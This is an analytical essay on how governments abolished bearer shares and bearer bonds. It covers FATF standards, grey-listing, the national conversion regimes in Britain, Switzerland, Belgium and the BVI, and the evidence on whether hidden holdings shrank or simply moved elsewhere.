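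The clearest case for exceptions appears in FATF's questions to companies, banks and other interested parties. FATF asked whether its definition was clear enough to avoid "excessive controls" on traceable and legitimate instruments, and how it should soften any that remained. It also asked whether the nominee rules would unduly restrict institutional investors. These worries were reasonable, because large investors hold ordinary shares through several layers of banks, and a careless definition could have banned the normal way of owning them in France. STEP, a professional association for people who work on trusts and estates, concentrated on nominees, at least according to Today's Wills and Probate, and asked FATF to clarify what it meant by a nominee director.

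Transparency groups wanted tighter rules for the certificates that remained. Open Ownership (2021), a non-profit that helps governments set up ownership registers, sent FATF a marked-up version of the draft that required companies to verify a bearer shareholder's identity as well as record it. It also let companies see the ownership information held by the custodian. FATF's final guidance mentions only recording the holder's identity, and it gives the authorities access to the custodian's information. Verification would have made a real difference, because a company that only records the name it is given may record a false one.

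The groups' larger complaint was about access to the registers. In *Financial Action Task Force adopts new standard on transparency in company ownership*, Transparency International welcomed the revision but regretted that FATF did not open the registers to the public or make a government authority responsible for verifying the entries. FATF's guidance says that countries "may consider" public access, but warns that access alone does not make the information accurate. It also cites privacy and security, which had played almost no part in the American dispute over bonds.

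Both groups reacted before FATF had published the full text. Transparency International announced that bearer shares "are now prohibited", while Open Ownership's *FATF recommendation 24* criticized FATF for not explicitly requiring countries to capture existing ones. The adopted rule falls between these two descriptions. It requires countries to deal with existing bearer shares, but they can do so by having the shares deposited with a custodian.

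### Ratings and lists

FATF enforces its rules mainly through mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries assess a government's laws and how well they work. The evaluators study the legislation, visit the country and interview its officials. They rate the country on each of the forty Recommendations, from "compliant" down to "non-compliant", and on eleven "Immediate Outcomes", which concern practical results. The fifth outcome covers whether the authorities can stop criminals from misusing companies and find out who owns them. A country with an excellent law on bearer shares could still do badly on that outcome if nobody applies the law.

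FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. The grey list is for those that have agreed to fix their problems under FATF's supervision, and the black list is for those that have not done enough and aren't cooperating. Grey-listing puts pressure on a country through foreign banks, especially the correspondent banks that its own banks use to send and receive international payments. Although the listing doesn't legally restrict any transaction, a correspondent bank may check each payment more carefully, and may reduce credit or end the relationship if the extra compliance work costs more than the business earns.

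*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, estimates what this costs a listed country. Countries get onto the list because they have weak institutions, which also put off investors, so a simple comparison with unlisted countries would exaggerate the effect. The paper uses two methods to deal with this problem. One follows each country over the quarters around its listing and uses machine learning to choose which other economic factors to control for. The other looks for a sudden break on the date FATF publishes its decision.

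With these methods, they find that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $10 billion a quarter, that is $130 million to $260 million. The break at the publication date is 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows change less, and those results are less robust. When a country leaves the list, it recovers only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, perhaps because a bank that has closed a correspondent account has little reason to pay to reopen it.

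*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021), had also found a large fall in inflows. But Lagarda and Verastegui review several earlier studies that found little or no effect, including one of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and another of 126 countries. They attribute this to the use of annual data, which can hide a sudden change, and this is plausible. Collin and colleagues (2016) studied monthly payment messages between banks and found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments. Listing seems likely to hurt a country, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the narrow ranges suggest.

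This pressure also has little to do with bearer shares in particular. Under the criteria that FATF used in its fourth round of evaluations, a country could get the worst possible rating on Recommendation 24 and stay off the list if its other ratings were good enough. A country could face a review if it had poor ratings on at least twenty of the forty Recommendations, or on three of six core ones, which did not include Recommendation 24. A government already close to the threshold might abolish bearer shares as an easy way to improve one rating, but a government with good ratings elsewhere is under much less pressure to do so.

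Much of the cost also falls on the wrong people. The whole country has less access to foreign money, while the profits from anonymous companies go to a few formation agents and their clients. Lagarda and Verastegui find that the loss of inflows is concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries that are more open to trade and foreign capital. They stress that they measured the effect on legitimate finance, and that their results don't show whether money laundering falls.

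### Austria's anonymous savings books

It is hard to find a country that clearly changed its law because of FATF. The two examples in FATF's guidance are France and Switzerland. France required bearer securities to be converted into electronic form in a law of December 1982, seven years before FATF existed. The title of Switzerland's law restricting bearer shares refers to a different body, the Global Forum, which sets standards for exchanging tax information. CFATF reports that St Kitts deleted the two sections of its Companies Act that allowed bearer shares, but this doesn't show why.

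The evidence is much better for Austria, although the case concerns bank accounts. Austrian banks offered savings books without requiring customers to identify themselves. Whoever had the book and its password could withdraw the money, so the owner could transfer an account by handing over both. Austria was a member of FATF, whose rules required banks to know their customers. FATF publicly criticised the books on these grounds in the late 1990s, but the criticism alone did not end them.

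In February 2000 FATF announced that it would suspend Austria's membership on 15 June unless the government committed to abolishing anonymous savings books and supported a bill to do so. The Austrian parliament passed the legislation shortly before the deadline, and FATF dropped the threat. Banks stopped opening anonymous books that November. From mid-2002, holders of existing ones had to identify themselves before making deposits or withdrawals.

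The timing and content of the law both closely match FATF's demand, so FATF's threat very likely had some effect. But the European Commission had also taken Austria to the European Court of Justice over the same accounts, and Austria might have lost there anyway. FATF probably determined when the books disappeared, and perhaps also how thoroughly.

Austria was also an unusually easy target. It was a wealthy FATF member, and suspension would have embarrassed it in front of governments it dealt with every week. The accounts were at supervised banks that could refuse to pay out. A small state that isn't an FATF member and earns part of its income from registering companies has less reputation to lose and more income at stake, and private holders keep the share certificates.

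### The American ban

The United States was slow to satisfy FATF on company ownership. In 2016 FATF's evaluators gave it the lowest rating on Recommendation 24, mainly because American states formed companies without asking who the beneficial owners were. Congress responded with the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021. Most of the act is about reporting beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. But one sentence forbids a corporation, limited liability company or similar entity formed under state or tribal law to issue a certificate in bearer form for any interest in the entity.

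In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all domestic companies from reporting their owners by narrowing the definition of "reporting company" to companies formed abroad that register to do business in the United States. The ban on bearer certificates still applies to domestic companies because it doesn't use that term. It covers any entity of the listed kinds that was formed under state or tribal law. FinCEN also can't repeal a statute by regulation.

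The ban is rather weak, however. The same section of the act penalises false or missing ownership reports and misuse of the reported information, but it has no specific penalty for issuing a bearer certificate. TEFRA did roughly the opposite, imposing heavy penalties on companies for bearer bonds without prohibiting them. The ban also applies only to issuing certificates, so unlike FATF's revised rule, it doesn't require old ones to be converted or immobilised. And since domestic companies no longer report their owners, FinCEN has lost the most obvious way of noticing a company whose owner can't be identified.

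FATF raised the American rating to "largely compliant" in 2024 because of the new reporting system. A year later, most of that system was gone. An evaluation covers the law at one moment, and a large country can reverse its reforms afterwards with little risk, because foreign banks are unlikely to stop dealing in dollars over a poor rating.

### How many countries comply

In its 2023 guidance, FATF reported that fewer than half of the countries evaluated were compliant or largely compliant with Recommendation 24. Only 9 percent were effective on the related outcome, preventing misuse in practice, which was the lowest share for any of the eleven outcomes.

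These figures are for the older and easier version of the rule. They also don't show how many countries had dealt with bearer shares, because the rating on Recommendation 24 also covers company registries, beneficial ownership, nominees and cooperation with foreign authorities. A country can fail on these even if it abolished bearer shares decades ago, or pass while it still has a few.

FATF decided to wait until its fifth round of evaluations to test countries against the 2022 version, so that they had time to change their laws. According to Lagarda and Verastegui, that round began in late 2025 and will take nearly six years. A complete count of the countries that have met the new standard is therefore unlikely before about 2031. Even then, someone will have to read the individual reports to make that count, because the rating also covers things other than bearer shares.

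## Converting or cancelling bearer shares already in circulation

A company doesn't know who holds its bearer shares, but it knows how many exist. In Britain, for example, its register has to record each share warrant it issues to bearer, the date of issue and the shares covered. A government can therefore act on the shares without finding the holder. It can order the company to withhold the dividends, ignore the votes and eventually sell or cancel the shares, unless the holder comes forward first. Britain, Switzerland and Belgium all used this method, but they differed mainly in how long they gave holders and how much holders lost if they missed the deadline.

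### Britain's nine months

Section 84 of the *Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015* took effect on 26 May 2015. From that day, no British company could issue a share warrant, even if its articles allowed it, and holders of existing warrants had nine months to exchange them for registered shares. Schedule 4 to the Act sets the other deadlines.

| Last day | For |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2015 | The company's first notice to warrant holders |
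| 25 December 2015 | Valid transfers of a warrant, and votes and dividends for its holder |
| 25 January 2016 | The company's second notice |
| 25 February 2016 | Surrender of a warrant in exchange for registered shares |
| 25 May 2016 | The company's application to the court to cancel any remaining warrants |

The company had no addresses for warrant holders, so it had to publish each notice in the Gazette, the government's official journal, and on its website if it had one. It also had to notify them through whatever channel it normally used. The news would probably have reached holders who collected dividends regularly, but probably not those who had left a warrant in a safe deposit box for ten years.

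After seven months, any sale of the warrant was void, so a holder could no longer avoid registering by selling it. The shares also lost their votes, and the company had to pay any dividend on them into a separate interest-bearing account. A holder who surrendered the warrant in the last two months received this money and recovered the suspended rights. The suspension was meant to get holders to surrender their warrants before they lost anything permanently, but two months was a short time for that, and a company that paid one dividend a year might not have had one due.

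To cancel a warrant and its shares, the company had to apply to the court, tell the registrar of companies immediately, and give the bearer notice of the application within 14 days. The court checked only whether the company had given both earlier notices or the bearer had learned of the change another way. If so, it had to cancel the warrant and the shares. Otherwise it made a "suspended cancellation order", which gave the company five working days to publish a new notice and the bearer a grace period of two months. The bearer's reasons for missing the deadline made no difference at this stage.

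Breaching almost any of these duties was a criminal offence for the company's officers, including "shadow directors", who run a company without formally holding office. An officer who was late with a new share certificate risked a fine of up to £1,000, plus a smaller one for each further day. An English court could impose an unlimited fine for failing to give a notice, apply to the court or make the payment into court. The company couldn't apply for voluntary striking off while a warrant was outstanding, so nobody could avoid the procedure by dissolving the company.

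Holders who did not surrender their warrants committed no offence. As with American bearer bonds, the government put the penalties on people it could find. But if a company's officers did nothing, no court cancelled the shares, and they continued to exist although nobody could vote or sell them. The Schedule did not require anyone to publish the total number of warrants surrendered or cancelled.

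### Two holders of 1,000 shares

Suppose a company has 10,000 shares with a nominal value of £1 each, issued decades ago for £1.50 each. It owns buildings worth £2 million and has no debts, so a share is now worth £200. Anna and Ben each hold a warrant for 1,000 shares, worth £200,000. In January 2016 the company pays a dividend of £4 a share out of its rents.

Anna hears about the change from her accountant and surrenders her warrant on 10 February 2016. The company enters her name in its register, which ends her anonymity. It pays her the £4,000 dividend with interest, so she loses no money. It must have her share certificate ready by 9 April.

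Ben does nothing. The company applies to the court on 4 April, and on 6 June the court cancels his warrant and his shares. By 19 June the company must pay into court the £1,500 it originally received for the shares and the £4,000 dividend, plus interest. (If the company had forgotten one of its notices, Ben would have had until 5 August to surrender.)

He can apply for this money between 6 December 2016 and 6 June 2019, but only if exceptional circumstances justify his failure to surrender. Even then he gets about £5,500 for a holding worth £200,000. If he doesn't apply, or the court refuses, the money goes to the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, unless a liquidator has claimed the £1,500 for the company's creditors.

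The government therefore gains very little. The company still owns the buildings but now has only 9,000 shares, so each share rises to about £222. The other shareholders gain £198,500 between them, including about £22,000 for Anna. The Schedule bases the payment on what investors originally paid for the shares. The older and more successful the company is, the less that price reflects what the shares are worth now.

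### Forced conversion in Switzerland

Switzerland converted bearer shares into registered shares before looking for their owners. According to *Former Bearer Shares Can Be Declared Void Retroactively* (2024), a note by the Swiss law firm MME, companies could no longer have bearer shares from 1 November 2019, with two exceptions, and on 1 May 2021 the law converted all the remaining ones. Holders did not have to hand in their certificates for the conversion to take effect.

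A registered share must be in someone's name, however, and some holders had never told the company who they were. The board had to record this in the share register and prevent them from exercising their rights, according to Homburger's *Automatic conversion of bearer shares into registered shares*. These holders could still register by applying to a court and proving they were shareholders. CMS's *Loss of property rights to converted bearer shares* (2024) gives the deadline for applying as 31 October 2024. The next day, the shares of anyone who had not applied became void, and the company received the same number of its own shares in their place. Other shareholders benefit much as they do in Britain, but the company's capital stays the same, and the company can presumably resell the shares.

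Swiss law gives a former shareholder a much better remedy than British law does. Under the amended Code of Obligations, in droit-bilingue.ch's *Federal Act of 30 March 1911*, she has ten years to claim compensation from the company. She must prove that she was a shareholder when the shares became void and that she lost them through no fault of her own. The company owes her the lower of the shares' true value at conversion and their value when she claims. She gets nothing if the company lacks enough freely disposable equity, so the claim is weakest against a company in financial difficulty.

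In its *Shareholder information* notice, the mountain railway company Jungfrau stated that holders without a court decision had lost their rights, that nobody could extend the deadline, and that these holders could claim compensation until 1 November 2034.

Switzerland also put pressure on the companies. According to Grant Thornton's *Reporting obligations of companies*, shareholders and companies have faced fines since November 2019 if they fail to report beneficial owners or keep the required registers. If a company neglects its registers or issues bearer shares unlawfully, a creditor, a shareholder or the commercial register can ask a court to make it comply, and the court may dissolve the company.

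The two exceptions are for companies with listed shares and for bearer shares that exist as entries in accounts with banks or other custodians. If the law had already converted such a company's shares, its shareholders could vote to turn them back into bearer shares. The watchmaker Swatch still has bearer shares. The Legal 500's *Shareholder Activism* (2025) reports that the investor Steven Wood, with about 0.5 percent of the shares, stood for Swatch's board in 2025 and won the support of over 60 percent of the bearer shareholders. He lost, largely because the founding family controlled 44 percent of the votes. People who use bearer shares to hide their ownership rarely take part in contested board elections, which gives some support to treating listed companies differently. Britain made no exception for listed companies. If cancellation took a public company below its minimum share capital,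 Schedule 4 gave it a fast way to re-register as a private one.

### Forced sale in Belgium

Belgium passed its law abolishing bearer securities on 14 December 2005 and gave holders until the end of 2013 to convert them. On 1 January 2014 the law converted the rest and put them in the issuer's name. McGuireWoods' *Conversion of Bearer Securities* (2012) explains that this would not make the issuer the owner. Nobody could exercise the rights attached to the securities until the true owner came forward.

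In 2015 the issuer had to sell whatever was still unclaimed. Eubelius' *Abolition of bearer securities* (2014), a law firm's guide, sets out the procedure. The issuer announced the sale one to three months in advance, in the Official Gazette and on the market operator's website. It sold listed securities on the stock market and unlisted ones at public auction. If nobody had traded an unlisted share recently, the auctioneer based the first target price on the company's net assets, and had to hold at least four more rounds if some shares didn't sell. The company itself could buy the securities, even beyond the usual limit of 20 percent of its capital. An owner could still claim the securities from the issuer until the date of the sale.

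The National Bank of Belgium, whose shares trade on the stock exchange, had 513 unclaimed shares. It began selling them on 25 February 2015, according to its *Unclaimed NBB shares*. Buyers also got the voting rights and dividends.

The issuer sent the proceeds, minus certain costs, to the Deposit and Consignments Fund, a state body that holds money for others. Any unsold securities went into the fund's name. From 2016 the owner could claim from the fund, but had to pay a fine of 10 percent of the value for each year that had started since the end of 2015. An owner whose shares had been sold for €10,000 would have received €9,000 in 2016, €5,000 in 2020 and €2,000 in 2023. From 1 January 2025 the fine was 100 percent, and a year later the State took whatever was left.

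The fine worked differently for unsold securities. Owners could pay the fine to get their securities back, and the fund calculated it from the 2015 price. If unlisted shares were worth €10,000 in 2015 and €30,000 in 2025, their owner could pay the full €10,000 fine and still gain €20,000.

The Deposito- en Consignatiekas held €181.4 million from the sales at the start of 2023 and €179.5 million at the end, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023*. It also collected €1.79 million in fines that year. At a rate of 80 percent, these fines imply claims of about €2.2 million, of which the owners would have kept only about €450,000. The fund had expected claims to decline. In September 2025, the Comité de monitoring's *Actualisatie 2025-2030* (2025), a Belgian budget forecast, projected that the State would receive €178 million in cash from these securities in 2026. If that proves right,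 owners claimed only about 1 percent of the remaining money after 2023.

These sums cover all kinds of bearer securities, including bonds and investment fund units. They leave out securities converted before 2014, so they don't show what fraction of holders came forward. We can't tell how much of the €178 million people were hiding, because some owners must have died without telling anyone about their certificates and others must have lost them.

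Claim periods also ended in Switzerland, in October 2024, and in the Netherlands, where the last deadline under the conversion act expired on 1 January 2026, according to *Het einde van het toonderaandeel* (2025). Blameless Swiss holders can still claim compensation until 2034, while blameless Belgian holders have nothing left to claim.

### Custodians in the British Virgin Islands

The British Virgin Islands (BVI), one of the main places where foreigners register companies, moved bearer shares to licensed custodians before abolishing them. By 2022, the law had long required a custodian to hold every bearer share, and companies could not issue new ones, according to Carey Olsen's *Key provisions of the BC Amendments and BC Regulations* (2022). On 1 July 2023, all remaining bearer shares became registered shares, and companies could no longer exchange registered shares for bearer shares, according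 to Mourant's *Upcoming amendments to the BVI business companies regime*.

This final conversion was easy, since each company could ask its custodian whose shares they were. Vistra's *A summary of changes to the BVI Business Companies Act* describes the change as having little effect, because hardly anyone still had bearer shares, which had become too expensive to maintain and had a bad reputation. Vistra sells company services and has an interest in presenting the BVI as clean, but the explanation makes sense. Holders had to pay a custodian and identify themselves to it, so bearer shares cost them extra and no longer kept them anonymous.

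Even with a custodian stage, nobody can contact some holders, and a government still has to decide what happens to the shares of those who don't hand in their certificates by the deadline. The advantage of the custodian stage is that this decision comes earlier, while bearer shares are still legal, so an honest holder who likes them loses less by complying.

### Innocent heirs

These laws most obviously hurt people who find a certificate among a dead relative's papers after the deadline. They have hidden nothing, and may have had no way of knowing that they owned anything. In the explanatory statement for its bill, published by the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the Belgian government admitted that people used bearer securities widely and lawfully and that only a minority abused the anonymity. So most people who lost securities under the law had probably done nothing wrong except miss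 the deadline.

In *Décision n° 2011-215 QPC* (2012), France's Constitutional Council considered whether the forced sale of old bearer securities violated the right to property. The finance act of 30 December 1981 required holders to present these securities for entry in an account, and from 3 November 1984 they couldn't exercise their rights until they did so. From 3 May 1988, issuers had to sell any securities still not presented and deposit the proceeds for the owners. A shareholder identified as Régis J. challenged the forced sale in a dispute with a hotel company.

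The 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man, which is still part of French constitutional law, allows the state to deprive someone of property only for public necessity and with fair compensation in advance. The Council held that this rule didn't apply because the law had changed the conditions for exercising holders' rights without depriving them of property. Holders could recover their rights whenever they chose by presenting their certificates, and if the issuer sold the securities, the money was still theirs.

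The law still had to pursue a public interest proportionately. The Council accepted that fighting tax fraud and making securities cheaper to administer were in the public interest. It found the law proportionate because holders had three and a half years to act, must have known about the requirement once their rights were suspended, and could claim the proceeds afterwards.

The argument that investors will ask why their dividends have stopped is weak for heirs, who may not know that the shares exist. Depositing the money is a much better answer because it protects people whom no notice could reach. Under a general French rule, given in French Business Law's *Article L518-24*, money left with the state deposit fund passes to the State only after thirty years without a payment in or out.

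This reasoning makes the British and Belgian laws look harder to defend, although the decision doesn't cover them. The table shows roughly what an heir could recover, ignoring costs, if her shares stayed worth 100,000 in the local currency. Years are counted from cancellation in Britain and Switzerland, from the start of 2016 in Belgium, and from the forced sale in France.

| | Claim in the second year | Claim in the fifth year | Claim in the twelfth year |
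|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Original issue price and suspended dividends, in exceptional circumstances | Nothing | Nothing |
| Switzerland | Up to 100,000, if blameless | Up to 100,000, if blameless | Nothing |
| Belgium | 80,000 | 50,000 | Nothing |
| France | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The British rule may be even harsher than the table suggests, because only a person who was "the bearer" of the warrant at the end of the seventh month can apply for the money. If Ben had died in January 2016 and his daughter had then found the warrant, a literal reading would bar her from applying in her own right, although his estate probably could apply.

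Even generous rules can be hard to use. In a written question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French member of parliament complained that the deposit fund no longer answered holders of old certificates and was sending them to the issuing banks, which were slow to help. The government replied that the procedure and the fund's duties hadn't changed since the 1981 law. In Luxembourg, before the state fund pays, the holder needs confirmation that nobody has blocked the certificate and that the claim hasn't lapsed. The Luxembourg Stock Exchange charges €550 for each issue and €110 for each security, plus VAT, so an heir with a single share worth €500 would lose money by claiming.

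The two usual arguments for forfeiture have some force, but neither requires the owner to lose the value of the shares. The first is that holders won't come forward without a serious threat, and Belgium's fine did give an owner a reason to claim in 2016 instead of 2020. The second is that a company can't leave some of its shares in suspense forever, since it needs to know who can vote on a merger. In France, though, the issuer got a paying shareholder on its register and the old owner kept a claim to the money. The anonymity had also ended well before any of these governments took anything. In Britain it ended in December 2015, when transfers became void, six months before Ben lost his £200,000. Taking the value of the shares after that needs its own justification, and I find it hard to see one for giving most of the money to the other shareholders.

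The drawback of a long claim period is that certificates keep some value until it ends. Belgian claimants normally had to prove ownership by handing in the paper, so someone could have bought an old certificate privately in 2017 and presented it to the fund as his own. He would have lost 20 percent to the fine, but a person trying to hide where his cash came from might have accepted that loss.

### Surrender without questions

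The same thing could happen during an ordinary surrender period, and without a fine. Suppose Ben had sold his warrant in 2005 for £150,000 to a man who paid in cash from selling drugs. In November 2015 this man takes the warrant to the company. Schedule 4 entitles the bearer to have his name on the register, and the company's officers commit an offence if his certificate is late. The schedule doesn't require the company to check his identity, ask whether he is acting for somebody else or find out how he got the warrant.

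He then sells the shares to an ordinary investor for £200,000. Before the exchange, he could have sold them only to someone willing to buy anonymous shares. If his bank asks about the money, he can show it a contract of sale and a certificate from a real company, so he has a respectable explanation for the money because of the law against bearer shares.

He runs some risk. The general law against money laundering still applies, and a solicitor or bank that handled the exchange for him would have to check who he was. If he used his own name, the register now connects him to £200,000 of shares from a particular date, and a tax inspector could ask how he paid for them. Unless somebody examines the new entries, though, the surrender mainly launders the holding rather than exposing it. The entries may reveal little about him if a nominee surrenders the warrant on his behalf.

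Other countries required more of holders. Belgian holders could move their securities into an account at a bank or other intermediary, which must identify its clients and the ultimate shareholders, according to NFPK, a Czech anti-corruption foundation. Belgium's Deposit and Consignments Fund identifies everyone involved in a new file by national register or company number, and Eubelius says it passed a successful claimant's name to the issuer. In Switzerland, late applicants had to convince a court that they were shareholders. These checks catch false names, but they don't necessarily reveal where the money came from. The Belgian fund was still planning a risk analysis for 2024, eight years after owners could first claim, to improve its controls against money laundering.

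Governments often avoid asking hard questions in a tax amnesty because people with something to hide would stay away. That risk matters less when the old certificates are about to become worthless. A drug dealer who doesn't surrender his certificates loses the shares, which is an acceptable result for the police. A government can therefore ask every holder for proof of identity, the name of the beneficial owner and an account of how he acquired the certificate.

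Requiring receipts would be a mistake, though, because an heir can rarely document what her grandfather paid for a share in 1960, and a drug dealer can forge a contract. A better rule would be to register the shares of anyone who proves their identity and plausibly explains how they got them, report unexplained holdings to the tax authority, and block sales and dividends on those holdings until the authority has reviewed them.

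A long conversion window also gives someone with a suspicious holding time to sell the certificate to a person with a cleaner record, who can then convert it without difficulty. Belgium's window lasted eight years, while Britain's lasted only seven months. But with a short window, more owners will miss the deadline because they are ill, abroad or unaware of it. A government can avoid most of this conflict by stopping transfers early and giving whoever owns a certificate on that date much longer to claim the shares or their value. Britain did set separate deadlines for transfers and claims, but they were only two months apart. The owner would also need some evidence that she had the certificate before transfers stopped, such as a bank's record of a safe deposit box or an inventory of the estate, since the certificate doesn't show when she bought it.

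## Checking whether hidden holdings shrank or moved

Bearer securities have become much rarer, but some owners may have moved their hidden wealth into other assets. American states and cities stopped issuing bearer bonds in 1983, and Britain, Switzerland, Belgium and others have since eliminated most of their companies' bearer shares. Suppose a drug dealer sold £200,000 of British bearer shares for cash in November 2015, just before transfers became void, and bought gold. If the buyer then surrendered the certificates and was registered as the owner, Britain would have fewer bearer shares, but the dealer would still be hiding £200,000.

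No published study seems to have estimated how much hidden wealth came into the open because governments abolished bearer bonds or bearer shares. Researchers have studied narrower questions, and some of the best work is about bank accounts and ordinary companies. That work shows how people respond to this kind of rule, but not what they did with their bearer certificates.

### What a good test would need

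According to Roberts, Congress had three aims for municipal bonds: to reduce evasion of estate, gift and capital gains taxes, to have fewer people hiding untaxed income in bonds, and eventually to eliminate a cash substitute that criminals could easily sell. A count of the remaining bearer bonds can show whether the last aim was met, but judging the effect on tax requires estimating how much people would have evaded if bearer bonds had stayed legal.

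To tell whether hidden holdings shrank or moved, a researcher needs a date when the rules changed, a comparison group that kept the old rules, and data on the other places people could have put their money. The American reform provides only the date. Every state and city had to switch at the same time, so no new municipal bearer bonds remained for comparison. The same problem undermined the Treasury's main study of interest rates. Evaders also didn't need to find a substitute right away, because they could buy old bearer bonds from other holders.

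National figures on tax evasion are too coarse to show whether registration reduced it. The IRS's estimate of the tax gap rose by an average of more than $7 billion a year between 1973 and 1981. Even if registration had narrowed the gap by $1 billion a year, a great success for such a cheap law, nobody could have detected the effect in these figures.

Data on substitutes matter because a ban that only moves holdings elsewhere can appear twice as effective as one that eliminates the same number. Suppose two tax havens each have 1,000 companies with bearer shares. One bans the shares, and 400 owners move their companies to the other, leaving 600 in the first and 1,400 in the second. A researcher who uses the second haven as the comparison group will conclude that the ban eliminated 800 companies with bearer shares, even though the total is still 2,000.

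### Gold, stamps and nominees

South Carolina and the National Governors' Association predicted this kind of displacement. They argued that evaders could switch to gold, antiques, stamps or coins, which are easy to carry and sell without a report to the IRS. Evaders could also keep buying municipal bonds but register them in somebody else's name.

Roberts replied that few of the substitutes had all the advantages of a bearer bond, and that none of them paid interest. He accepted that the objections exposed some imperfections in the law, but thought investigators would still have more information than before.

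The interest an evader gives up is a real cost, and we can get a rough idea of its size. Take someone in 1983 with $100,000 of undeclared income, who pays tax at the top rate of 50 percent. He has three choices:

| What he does with the $100,000 | What he has after ten years |
|---|---|
| Hides it in bearer municipal bonds at 8 percent and reinvests the interest | about $216,000 |
| Declares it, pays the tax and buys registered municipal bonds at 8 percent | about $108,000 |
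| Hides it in gold, and the price doesn't change | $100,000 |

Without bearer bonds, evasion pays much less. But the honest taxpayer needs about nine years to catch up with an evader whose gold never rises in value, and some evaders would have expected gold to rise. The table leaves out the risks of theft, a fall in the gold price and getting caught, all of which make holding gold less attractive. I still think Roberts' point is a good explanation of why evaders liked bearer bonds, but only a moderately good reason to think they would give up evasion without them.

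The point about interest also doesn't apply to nominees, who can hold a bond that pays interest. For nominees, Roberts relied on his argument that registration forces the evader to commit at least one more crime. How much that deters him depends on the method he uses. If his brother-in-law poses as the owner, someone may well have to lie on a form. But if a company buys the bond, the company really is the owner, so the register is accurate even though it doesn't name the person behind the company.

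For *The Puppet Masters* (2011), a book on how corrupt officials hide assets, the Stolen Asset Recovery Initiative (StAR) of the World Bank and the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime asked firms that form companies about their fees. The firms charged $800 to $6,000 to set up an anonymous shell company, which has no real business of its own, and slightly less for each year after that. At the top of this range, the yearly fee is roughly 0.6 percent of a $1 million holding but nearly 6 percent of a $100,000 one, which would use up most of the interest. Prices in the 1980s may have been quite different, but these fees suggest that registration did most to discourage people with modest sums to hide, while anyone with a large fortune could pay for another hiding place.

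The states' other complaint, that an inspector has to know which bond to ask about, was mostly right. One exception is when a city breaks the conditions for tax exemption. Its bondholders then owe tax on their interest, and the IRS has to find all of them. If the bonds are registered, the IRS can start from the register for that issue without already having a suspect. Roberts had no evidence of how often this happened or how much tax the IRS recovered.

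### How often bearer shares turn up in corruption cases

For *The Puppet Masters*, StAR collected 150 cases of grand corruption, meaning corruption by senior public officials, from 1980 onwards. The cases came from publicly available official and secondary sources, according to a StAR fact sheet (2021). Companies helped hide the money in 128 of them. Trusts appeared in about 15 percent and foundations in about 13 percent. Bearer shares or share warrants appeared in roughly 1 percent, which is one or two cases.

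A later collection of cases suggests the same. FATF and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, analysed 106 cases of concealed ownership for a report first published in July 2018 (FATF and Egmont Group, 2021). They found that shell companies were a key feature of these schemes and that criminals exploited bearer shares less frequently.

These are the most direct figures on how much criminals used bearer shares, but they can't show the effect of abolition because neither collection compares countries or periods with and without a ban. Bearer shares were legal in many countries for most of the years that StAR covers, so abolition doesn't explain why they are rare in its sample. One or two cases are also too few to show a trend, and they don't establish that abolition had little to achieve. Even if StAR had drawn its 150 cases at random, finding two would be compatible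 with a true share of almost 5 percent.

The bigger problem is that investigators only know about the schemes they have uncovered, and bearer shares make a scheme harder to uncover. Suppose 100 corrupt officials used bearer shares and investigators uncovered 2 of those schemes, while 1,000 used ordinary shell companies and investigators uncovered 100. Bearer shares would then account for about 9 percent of all the schemes but only about 2 percent of the known ones.

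Investigators from Latin America and the Caribbean told StAR that bearer-share companies were still a problem in money laundering investigations and that the anonymity prevented detection. They may have been generalising from a few frustrating cases, but StAR heard a similar complaint about trusts. Prosecutors find a trust's role so hard to prove that they often leave it out of the charges, and the trust then never appears in the court documents StAR used to build its database. Bearer shares could easily be missing from the database for the same reason.

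Banks may also have driven bearer shares out of use before many governments did. Compliance officers told StAR that no bank with any standards would accept a company whose bearer shares were still circulating freely. The bank would typically insist that its own agent hold the certificates. In Panama, which still had no legal restrictions on bearer shares when StAR was writing, banks generally refused such companies, and a director had to sign a notarised declaration naming the shareholder before a bank would deal with the company. If bearer shares became less useful from 2000 to 2020, banks were partly responsible, and a study that looked only at the dates of the laws would overstate the laws' effect.

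One case that StAR describes shows why removing bearer shares might not have stopped a scheme that used them. A company in the British Virgin Islands (BVI), Harptree Holdings, bought a block of flats and an apartment hotel in Belgium with money from the Zambian government. An English judge found in 2007 that the purchase was a reward for a financial adviser's part in a conspiracy connected to Frederick Chiluba, Zambia's former president. The London solicitor who set up the company had earlier told his regulator that he had "no idea" whether the adviser or somebody else held the bearer shares. (The judge found the solicitor liable for dishonest assistance, but the Court of Appeal held that the evidence showed only negligence.)

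The bearer shares allowed the solicitor to deny knowing who owned the company. But Harptree also had nominee directors, and there was a Luxembourg company in between. If the BVI had banned bearer shares years earlier, the conspirators could have used a nominee shareholder as well, and the structure would have looked much the same to outsiders.

It is slightly odd, then, that CFATF presents FATF's tougher 2022 rule as a result of the FATF and Egmont report, which found bearer shares to be one of the less common methods of hiding ownership. The rule is still defensible, because a ban does businesses little harm even if it catches few people. StAR saw hardly any business reason to keep bearer shares, since an electronic register transfers shares more efficiently.

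### From the British Virgin Islands to Panama

The clearest sign that bearer shares moved comes from the Panama Papers, the leaked internal records of Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian firm that set up offshore companies. When the British Virgin Islands cracked down on bearer shares in 2005, Mossack Fonseca moved its bearer-share clients to Panama, according to *The hunt for bearer shares* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which analysed the leak. The records cover nearly 40 years and more than 210,000 companies in 21 jurisdictions, according to *Explore the Panama Papers Key Figures* by Carvajal, Cabra and colleagues.

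This is direct evidence about bearer shares, from the records of the firm that moved the business. A ban in one haven sent business to another, which is consistent with the worry that led FATF to ask every country for the same rule. The evidence doesn't show how many clients accepted the new BVI rules instead, or what other firms' clients did.

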